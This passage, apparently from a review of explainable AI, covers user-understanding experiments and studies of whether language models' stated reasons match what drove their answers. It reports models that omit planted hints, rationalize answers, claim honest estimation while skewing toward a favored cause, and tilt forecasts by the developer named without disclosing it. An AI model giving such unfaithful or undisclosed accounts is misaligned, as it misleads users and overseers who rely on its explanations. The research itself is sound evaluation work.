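People did no better by answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. Most of them had no training in the subjects, so even when they could tell that an answer was probably wrong, they didn't know a better one. A cardiologist who reads "I am not sure about this dose", by contrast, can work out another.

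## Experiments on whether users come to understand

Experiments on understanding need answers that researchers can check, as Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on confidence did. If a physician claims to understand a dosing program, a researcher can describe a new patient and ask what dose the program will recommend.

### Tests that a user can fail

Mueller and colleagues favor prediction tasks because they hold that a successful explanation should let users predict what a system will do, including when it will be wrong. The researcher has to choose the cases carefully. If a program lowers the dose for 80 of 100 patients, a user who always answers "lower" will score 80% without understanding the program. The researcher can avoid this by using equal numbers of each outcome, or by changing one fact about a patient and asking whether the dose will change.

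Another test is to ask users where the system will fail. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, mention an experiment in which participants had to say why an AI system might make a mistake. This is close to what Swartout wanted explanations for, but people who know about a weakness don't always guard against it. The 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues quotes a study from 2003 in which people who learned why an automated aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Perhaps they felt they now knew all the cases in which it would err.

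Researchers can also record how often users accept right and wrong advice. This result matters most for patients, but it tests understanding only indirectly. A cardiologist may reject a dangerous dose because she knows digitalis, without understanding the system. And in Rismani and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who better understood a writing assistant tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions.

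*Evaluating XAI* compared rule-based explanations with explanations based on past examples. It reports that the rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but that neither kind of explanation taught them to predict what the system would do. This is discouraging for traces like MYCIN's, which also report the rule behind a single conclusion.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

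Many researchers ask users how well they understand a system, which is much easier than testing them, but people are bad at judging their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then had them write an explanation or apply their knowledge. People's ratings fell when they rated themselves again. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

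The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. People usually know whether they can name the capital of Peru, but they find it harder to tell whether their account of a mechanism is complete. They may also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together. A patient who has learned the word "automaticity" from a dosing program could easily make this mistake.

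In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a machine-learning model. They recruited 40 people through a university mailing list for moderated sessions and another 107 online. Participants acted as lenders on a website where a model predicted each applicant's risk of default.

A table showed 16 applicants at a time and shaded each detail by how much it had raised or lowered the prediction. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. The figures came from SHAP, the method whose charts the cardiovascular specialists had liked. Participants could load more applicants, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

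They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took a test of eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. These are the averages:

| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | No rating | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
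| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. On the eight-question test, they averaged 2.66 correct answers and the participants with a moderator averaged 2.85, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing. The test was strict, since most questions asked for one of five ranges of risk and a neighboring range counted as wrong. By the end, though, the online participants had a lower opinion of their understanding than before they saw any explanation.

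That last drop isn't very surprising, because anyone who learns they got three out of eight questions right may feel less sure of themselves. The drop after writing is better evidence of an illusion, because participants had received no new information. At that stage, 48% of participants with a moderator lowered their rating, but the online participants showed no significant drop. The online participants had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for the other group, and they made larger errors on the test but felt more confident in their answers.

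The study doesn't show how much people learned from the explanations, because everyone saw them before the test. The small advantage over guessing might have come from seeing the predictions alone.

The study does support the complaint that reasons for one decision are local. Participants could follow the explanation for a single applicant but struggled to judge how typical it was. Some inferred rules from a few details, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed other details that mattered. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues reported a related result from their colleague Lamia Alam's work on a simulated diagnosis system. Reasons for single decisions made users more satisfied at the time, while descriptions of how the whole system worked affected their final judgments of how well they understood it. Those judgments were also ratings, so they may reflect the same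 illusion.

Language models may worsen people's overconfidence in their own understanding. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference poster, reports that using ChatGPT widens the gap between how well people think they can explain something and how they rate the explanation they then produce. This finding concerns the subjects people asked about, not ChatGPT itself, but a physician who asks a chatbot about digitalis could overestimate their understanding of both the drug and the chatbot.

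### True explanations and whole ones

An explanation can mislead by including something false or by leaving something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied these faults separately. They call an explanation *sound* to the extent that it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the system.

To recommend music, their program searched 200,000 users of the website Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were most like the participant's, and took artists from their lists. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to the songs and read explanations on paper.

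The soundest explanations showed some of the actual decision trees, while the least sound replaced all 100 trees with a single test on one feature. The most complete explanations listed all 15 similar listeners, gave the program's certainty, and included a chart of the whole process. The least complete listed only five listeners and omitted the certainty and the chart. Each participant received one of four versions: high on both qualities, medium on both, sound but incomplete, or complete but unsound.

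After each song, a researcher asked participants why the program had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues counted the correct statements in the answers, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

The researchers expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. But people given the fullest version, which was high in both soundness and completeness, earned three of the four best scores, including the highest, 8.4. In a questionnaire at the end, they were the only ones who correctly described how the program chose songs. Most people with the medium version did poorly, and some of the worst scores came from people given sound but incomplete explanations.

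Soundness alone may have hurt because the real decision trees were hard to read. People given the real trees kept returning to them and looked at the chart of the whole process about half as often as people given the simplified version.

Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs in front of them. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose pairing explanations to prevent this kind of error, in which users infer something false that the explanation never stated.

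The participants also had trouble identifying what was wrong with a bad explanation. Those given the complete but unsound version gave the three lowest trust scores, so they seem to have noticed a problem. But they rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete, when the reverse was true.

These results are only suggestive, because each version had just four or five participants. A researcher also questioned them after every song, which probably made them think harder than most people do about a playlist. The scores measured what people could say about the program, not whether they could predict its next song. These abilities can be quite different, as Popowski and colleagues showed in a 2026 experiment in which people often predicted how an algorithm would rank posts without any explanation.

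If the pattern holds for expert systems, a list of the other conditions the program checks, and of those it ignores, might improve a physician's mental model more than further detail about one patient's dose. A true medical reason for that dose is sound but covers very little of the program, and more such detail would still leave the justification incomplete.

### Whether people and AI do better together

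By 2020 several experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that when a system is much more accurate than its users, anything that pushes them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it. In one of the earlier experiments, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time.

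Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words that supported the recommendation.

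People and AI together beat either alone. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which wasn't significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the books or the logic questions either.

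Explanations did change what people accepted. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out in an average. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. Suppose explanations made people one percentage point more accurate on those 42 and five points less accurate on the other eight. On average, each person would judge 0.42 more reviews correctly in the first group and 0.40 fewer in the second, so the overall score would barely change.

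The logic questions come close to a test of pure justification. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations for these questions, so a team member condensed the explanations of correct answers from a preparation book and made up a supporting argument for each wrong answer. Neither kind of explanation was based on how the AI had chosen its answer. People who read an argument for the AI's answer did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who saw only its confidence.

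On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews the AI got wrong, and participants learned the correct answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing an argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

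Participants liked these explanations more than the results justified. On the logic questions, those who saw the explanations did about as well as those who saw only the AI's confidence, but 63% of the first group found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of the second.

### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

Chatbots now give an argument for almost every answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these arguments, and the links beside them, affect users' reliance on the answers. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and had deliberately made half of them wrong.

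Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people adopted Theta's answer and how often their final answer was right.

| Shown with the answer | Adopted right answers | Adopted wrong answers | Final answer right, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
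| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people adopted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

Explanations therefore did slightly more good than harm, but apparently not because people could tell good ones from bad. When there were no sources, participants rated the quality of Theta's justifications at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. A specific argument about lungs or Brazil was hardly more informative to these readers than a fixed sentence praising the builders.

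The best choice also depends on how accurate the model is. Current models answer far more than half of such questions correctly. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have reached the right answer in 63% of cases with no support, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would do better than sources because agreeing with Theta would usually be right. When Theta was wrong, though, people would still reach the right answer only 17% of the time with an explanation, compared with 32% with sources.

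Participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who hadn't. Careful people may click more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. Most of the people who clicked still got the answer wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Random links like those in Ding and colleagues' experiment would presumably have helped less.

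Kim and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict Theta's next mistake, so better reliance in their study isn't evidence of a better mental model. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine believed, at least to some extent, that its explanations described how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

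### Reasons that are cheap to check

Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People adopted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

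Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions that had them might have differed from the others in other ways. The result still makes sense, because a reader could catch the mistake by doing one division, without knowing any geography. Less encouragingly, people still accepted the answer seven times out of ten.

A reason is most useful for rejecting bad advice when checking it takes less work than solving the problem, and when wrong advice tends to fail the check. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand could take an hour, but multiplying them takes a minute, and if the claim were false, the product would not be 8,633. A justification like this lets users catch errors even if it doesn't explain how the program works or how it found the factors.

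Few medical reasons are that easy to check. If a dosing program reports that it lowered the dose because the patient's calcium is 13, a physician can compare the number with the laboratory report in seconds and catch a typing error. But checking whether a calcium of 13 calls for cutting the dose by one-fifth might take an afternoon in the library.

Checking also works only on what the program mentions, so it would not expose a program that ignores kidney function.

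### STEAMER and learning by trying things

People can learn how something behaves by experimenting with it. In 1984, Hollan, Hutchins and Weitzman described STEAMER, a program they built to teach US Navy trainees about the steam plants that drove ships. It simulated a plant and displayed it in diagrams, including one of the basic steam cycle. A trainee could operate the controls on the screen and watch the rest of the plant respond.

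The simulation was meant to give trainees a mental model they could use to predict what the plant would do next. A manual can justify a step in a procedure by giving the engineering reason or by noting that experienced engineers insist on it. In a simulation, trainees who doubt the step can skip it and see what happens without damaging a ship.

The title of the 1984 article calls STEAMER an "interactive inspectable simulation-based training system", and *Towards Tutor Compilers* (Forbus, 1991) also lists it among simulations for training. Some later accounts instead describe it as a tool with which experts could build their own knowledge bases, perhaps because people used its graphical editor to create the diagrams. Either way, STEAMER is weak support for the claim that appeals to authority win trust without understanding, although Mueller and colleagues cited it in connection with that claim.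 It is a better example of the alternative they wanted. The Navy installed it in three of its schools, but it probably had only a modest effect on teaching there.

A dosing program could let physicians change a patient's calcium from 13 to 10 and see whether the dose changes. A physician who changed the kidney results and saw the dose stay the same would learn that the program had failed to account for the change. Mueller and colleagues report that letting users explore a system and correct its reasoning has improved users' mental models of it, especially when they could undo their changes.

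Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could invent a loan applicant and vary the details, but they still predicted the model's behavior poorly. Most had only a few minutes with it. One participant thought that repeating the exercise would lead to a much better understanding. That is plausible but worth testing, since people overrate their own understanding.

What users learn by experimenting with a program can also become outdated if developers keep updating it or it continues to learn from new data. Unlike the laws governing steam, a program's weaknesses can change, so a physician who carefully worked them out in January may be guarding against the wrong ones by June.

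## Whether language models' stated reasons match their process

When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN looked up its record of the consultation and translated the rule it found there. A language model keeps no such record. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, including when a user asks why it gave an answer. The explanation may be a sound justification, like the accounts REX reconstructed, without describing what led to the answer.

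A language model may give reasons before its answer, after it or through citations. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it as input when it continues, but many commercial models show users only a summary of it. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe how the model produced the answer. A citation suggests that a claim came from the cited source, but the model may have learned the claim in training and then picked a source that supports it.

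### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the main test of these reasons on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say D, and ask again with a hint in its favor. One hint was that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed the answer was D.
3. If the model now answers D, count it as swayed by the hint.
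4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the question is about digitalis, and an appeal to a professor's authority makes the model switch its answer to D. The model might then write two paragraphs about calcium and the heart without mentioning the professor, and the user would see only a medical argument.

Comparing the two prompts gives fairly direct evidence, because the researcher knows exactly how they differ. The comparison can show whether the stated reasoning left out an influence the researcher planted, but not what else shaped the answer or how often such influences arise in ordinary use.

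In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published a well-known early test of whether language models' stated reasons match their process. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option, and the models then favored the first option on new questions. When asked for explanations, the models generally rationalized their choices without mentioning the pattern.

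In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought, by including six kinds of hint in questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. This is unfortunate because readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had more confidence in longer explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that the question contained no hints but gave an answer that followed one.

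Young's own study covered 12 models that anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Expert opinions and earlier answers come up in ordinary conversations far more often than stolen answer keys, so the 79.4% figure may be the least relevant to most users.

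DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and different scoring criteria may account for the difference. For the main figures, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Scoring can make a large difference, since this method put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 53.9%, while a second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", put it at 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor, includes a stated plan to solve the problem independently and then argues for D would pass the search but might fail the stricter test. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

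A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Whether current models credit what changed their answers

A model can also err by crediting something that made no difference. Zhou, Sang and colleagues counted both errors in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). They gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, along with an answer tentatively suggested by a user. The models had to end with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on.

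To test whether a suggestion had influenced a model's answer, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. If the model had accepted the suggestion but gave that answer at most once without it, they counted the suggestion as influential. If the model gave the answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not accepted it, they counted it as not influential. They dropped the unclear cases. Repeating the question reduced the risk of mistaking a chance change of answer for an effect of the suggestion.

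| Model | Credited the suggestion when it changed the answer | Credited it when it made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model credits suggestions that mattered and how often it doesn't credit suggestions that didn't matter. GPT-5.5 scores 55% on the first and 77% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 66%, the highest of the eleven models. Guessing would score 50%.

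GPT-5 mini credited the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered and 65% of those where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so a user learns little from the acknowledgment. Claude Opus 5.5's rare acknowledgments are informative, but it left out the suggestion in 90% of the cases where it mattered and 98% of those where it didn't, so a user learns almost nothing from an omission.

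Suppose a physician writes, "I was thinking of 0.125 mg. What dose would you give?" and the model also recommends 0.125 mg. If the model would have recommended that dose without the physician's suggestion, the physician has a second opinion. If not, its agreement adds no evidence, like that of Goldman's colleague who agrees with the expert regardless. The physician cannot tell from the recommendation which is the case.

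Wrong suggestions changed the leading models' answers to only 0.6% to 5.9% of the trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of the questions about misconceptions. The 10% figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore based on just 126 cases. The test also cannot detect when a suggestion only increased a model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway.

Zhou and colleagues then used the repeated questions to train smaller models to write more accurate final lines. Balanced accuracy for one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49% to 86% on a separate set of questions. Training the same model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning left its final line no better than chance. Training can therefore improve disclosure, although the improved model still made an error in about one response in six. The physician can run a version of the test by starting a new conversation and asking about the dose without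 suggesting one.

Users have more trouble spotting an influence on a model's answer when it comes from something they never typed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to disclose that the answer was tailored to the preference when the tool supplied it. Disclosure was also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or browsing history. Users who have just stated an opinion can be wary when a model agrees with them, but they have no such warning when the model inferred the opinion from their browsing history.

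Influences can also come from the model itself. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million and then revised this step by step to 36 million, while repeating that it was estimating honestly and ignoring the bet.

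A single run like this doesn't prove bias, because an honest estimator might also revise a number downward. The evidence of bias comes from many runs in which the researchers switched which side helped the good cause, and most models' estimates shifted with it. Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming to help the good cause.

Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the bet is artificial. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results do not rank models fairly. In a more realistic test, they asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this influence. An investor could read a reasonable argument for the forecast without learning that naming a different company would have changed it.

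### Omission and invention

The giraffe reasoning included a false statement about how the model reached its estimate, but most failures in the hint tests are omissions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think researchers too readily treat such omissions as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful. Any verbal account of a model's computation must leave most of it out. Such an account could be sound but incomplete, in the terms Kulesza and colleagues used for music recommendations.

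To test whether chains of thought that fail to mention a hint still contribute to the answer, Zaman and Srivastava replaced them with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% in one.

They also found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for D, which might then lead it to choose D. The arguments would have helped produce the answer rather than being made up afterwards. But a user reading them still would not learn that the model would have argued for B if the prompt had left out the professor's opinion.

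Another of their results is less persuasive. They had models answer the same question many times and calculated how often at least one chain of thought would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 attempts, which they took as a sign that the model had often left the hint out for brevity. But if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one. With two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

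Written reasoning seems to matter most on hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Much of that reasoning was performative, written after the model had in effect settled on its answer.

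Boppana and colleagues found more signs of genuine reasoning on difficult graduate-level science questions. When they used the probes to stop the models early, they could cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions but only up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Similarly, a person may know 6 × 7 by heart but need paper for 6,847 × 793. This result doesn't contradict the hint tests, because the written steps can be necessary to the answer and still omit something that influenced it.

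### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Early research had discouraging results for explanations that users request after a model has answered. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers to similar questions.

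More recent results are more favorable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it either beforehand or afterward. Five other language models then predicted its judgment of a real case that differed from the first in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

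The researchers measured the explanation's value as the share of possible improvement it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contained information about that model, not just good general arguments for its answer.

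Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle is a respectable reason, but it gave the wrong idea of what the model would do next, as Cedar Bank's letter did.

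This test is more relevant than the hint tests to whether a user can form a mental model, because it measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer in the next case. It doesn't show that the explanation describes what happened in the first case, since a description of the model's general habits could help just as much. The predictors were also language models, so the study doesn't show that the same explanations would improve a physician's predictions.

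### Comparing self-descriptions with mechanisms

Researchers can also compare what a model writes about itself with what they find inside it. This is difficult for ordinary users, who have no access to the model's internal activity. They can get a self-explanation just by asking a follow-up question in a chat, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the main practical advantage of self-explanations.

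*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports an attempt to train models to accurately describe their own internal features and the causes of their outputs. The researchers scored the descriptions against the results of interpretability methods, which examine a model's workings directly. Models described themselves better than other models described them. The researchers took this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can use information about itself that is hard to get from outside.

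*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) interprets the advantage as a result of how the models are built. A model already operates in its own internal format, while any other model first has to learn to translate it. On this interpretation, the advantage would not be evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This is a good objection to calling the result introspection, but it doesn't make the descriptions less accurate.

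A bigger problem for users is that the models in this experiment had special training, so an ordinary chatbot's reply to "why?" may be much less accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which a model's stated judgments about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which is optimistic about training models to explain themselves, still recommends verifying that explanations track a model's behavior before treating them as evidence of how it makes decisions.

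### Citations that support a claim but did not produce it

Citations are easier to check than statements about a model's internal workings, but a correct citation can still misidentify where the model got its claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that receives several documents, is asked for the capital of Germany, and answers "Berlin", citing a document that says so. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the document also helped produce the answer. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then looked for a document that agreed, the paper calls the citation *post-rationalized*.

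Researchers tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents that a search system supplies. They took short phrases that the model had previously supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other documents without adding any relevant facts. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. This shows that the model often chose citations by matching words. The result is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the experiment didn't test whether they depended on the original documents.

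In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models relied on documents or memory. If a model had answered a question with a year that appeared in the documents, the researchers replaced that year with a false one throughout and asked again. A model that gave the false year was relying on the documents, while one that repeated the original year was relying on memory.

In six fairly small and old models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as to claims taken from the documents. The share of claims from memory depended on how much the documents were changed. When dates were moved by only two to five years, it was 4.6% for one model and 8.5% for another. When they were moved by more than a century, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Editing a document also introduces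 a conflict between the document and the model's memory that was absent from the original question. The test can show which source a model follows when the two conflict, but when they agree, both may contribute.

In practice, a model's memory does sometimes conflict with the source it cites. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its digitalis guideline, which recommends 0.25 mg for a certain kind of patient. The model gives the right dose and cites the guideline, and nobody can tell whether it used the guideline or its memory. The hospital then lowers the recommended dose to 0.125 mg. If the model was relying on memory, it may keep recommending 0.25 mg and citing the guideline.

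A physician who opens the guideline will notice the mistake without knowing how the model works. Like the factors of 8,633, a reason that someone can check is useful even if the model reached its claim some other way. Wallat and colleagues worry about faithfulness, but they agree that citations make claims easier to verify.

Someone has to check the sources, however, and most users in the citation experiments never opened one. Software may not be a reliable substitute. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it could not distinguish between claims that models made from memory and claims based on the documents. With one model, the program failed even though none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the year the model had given.
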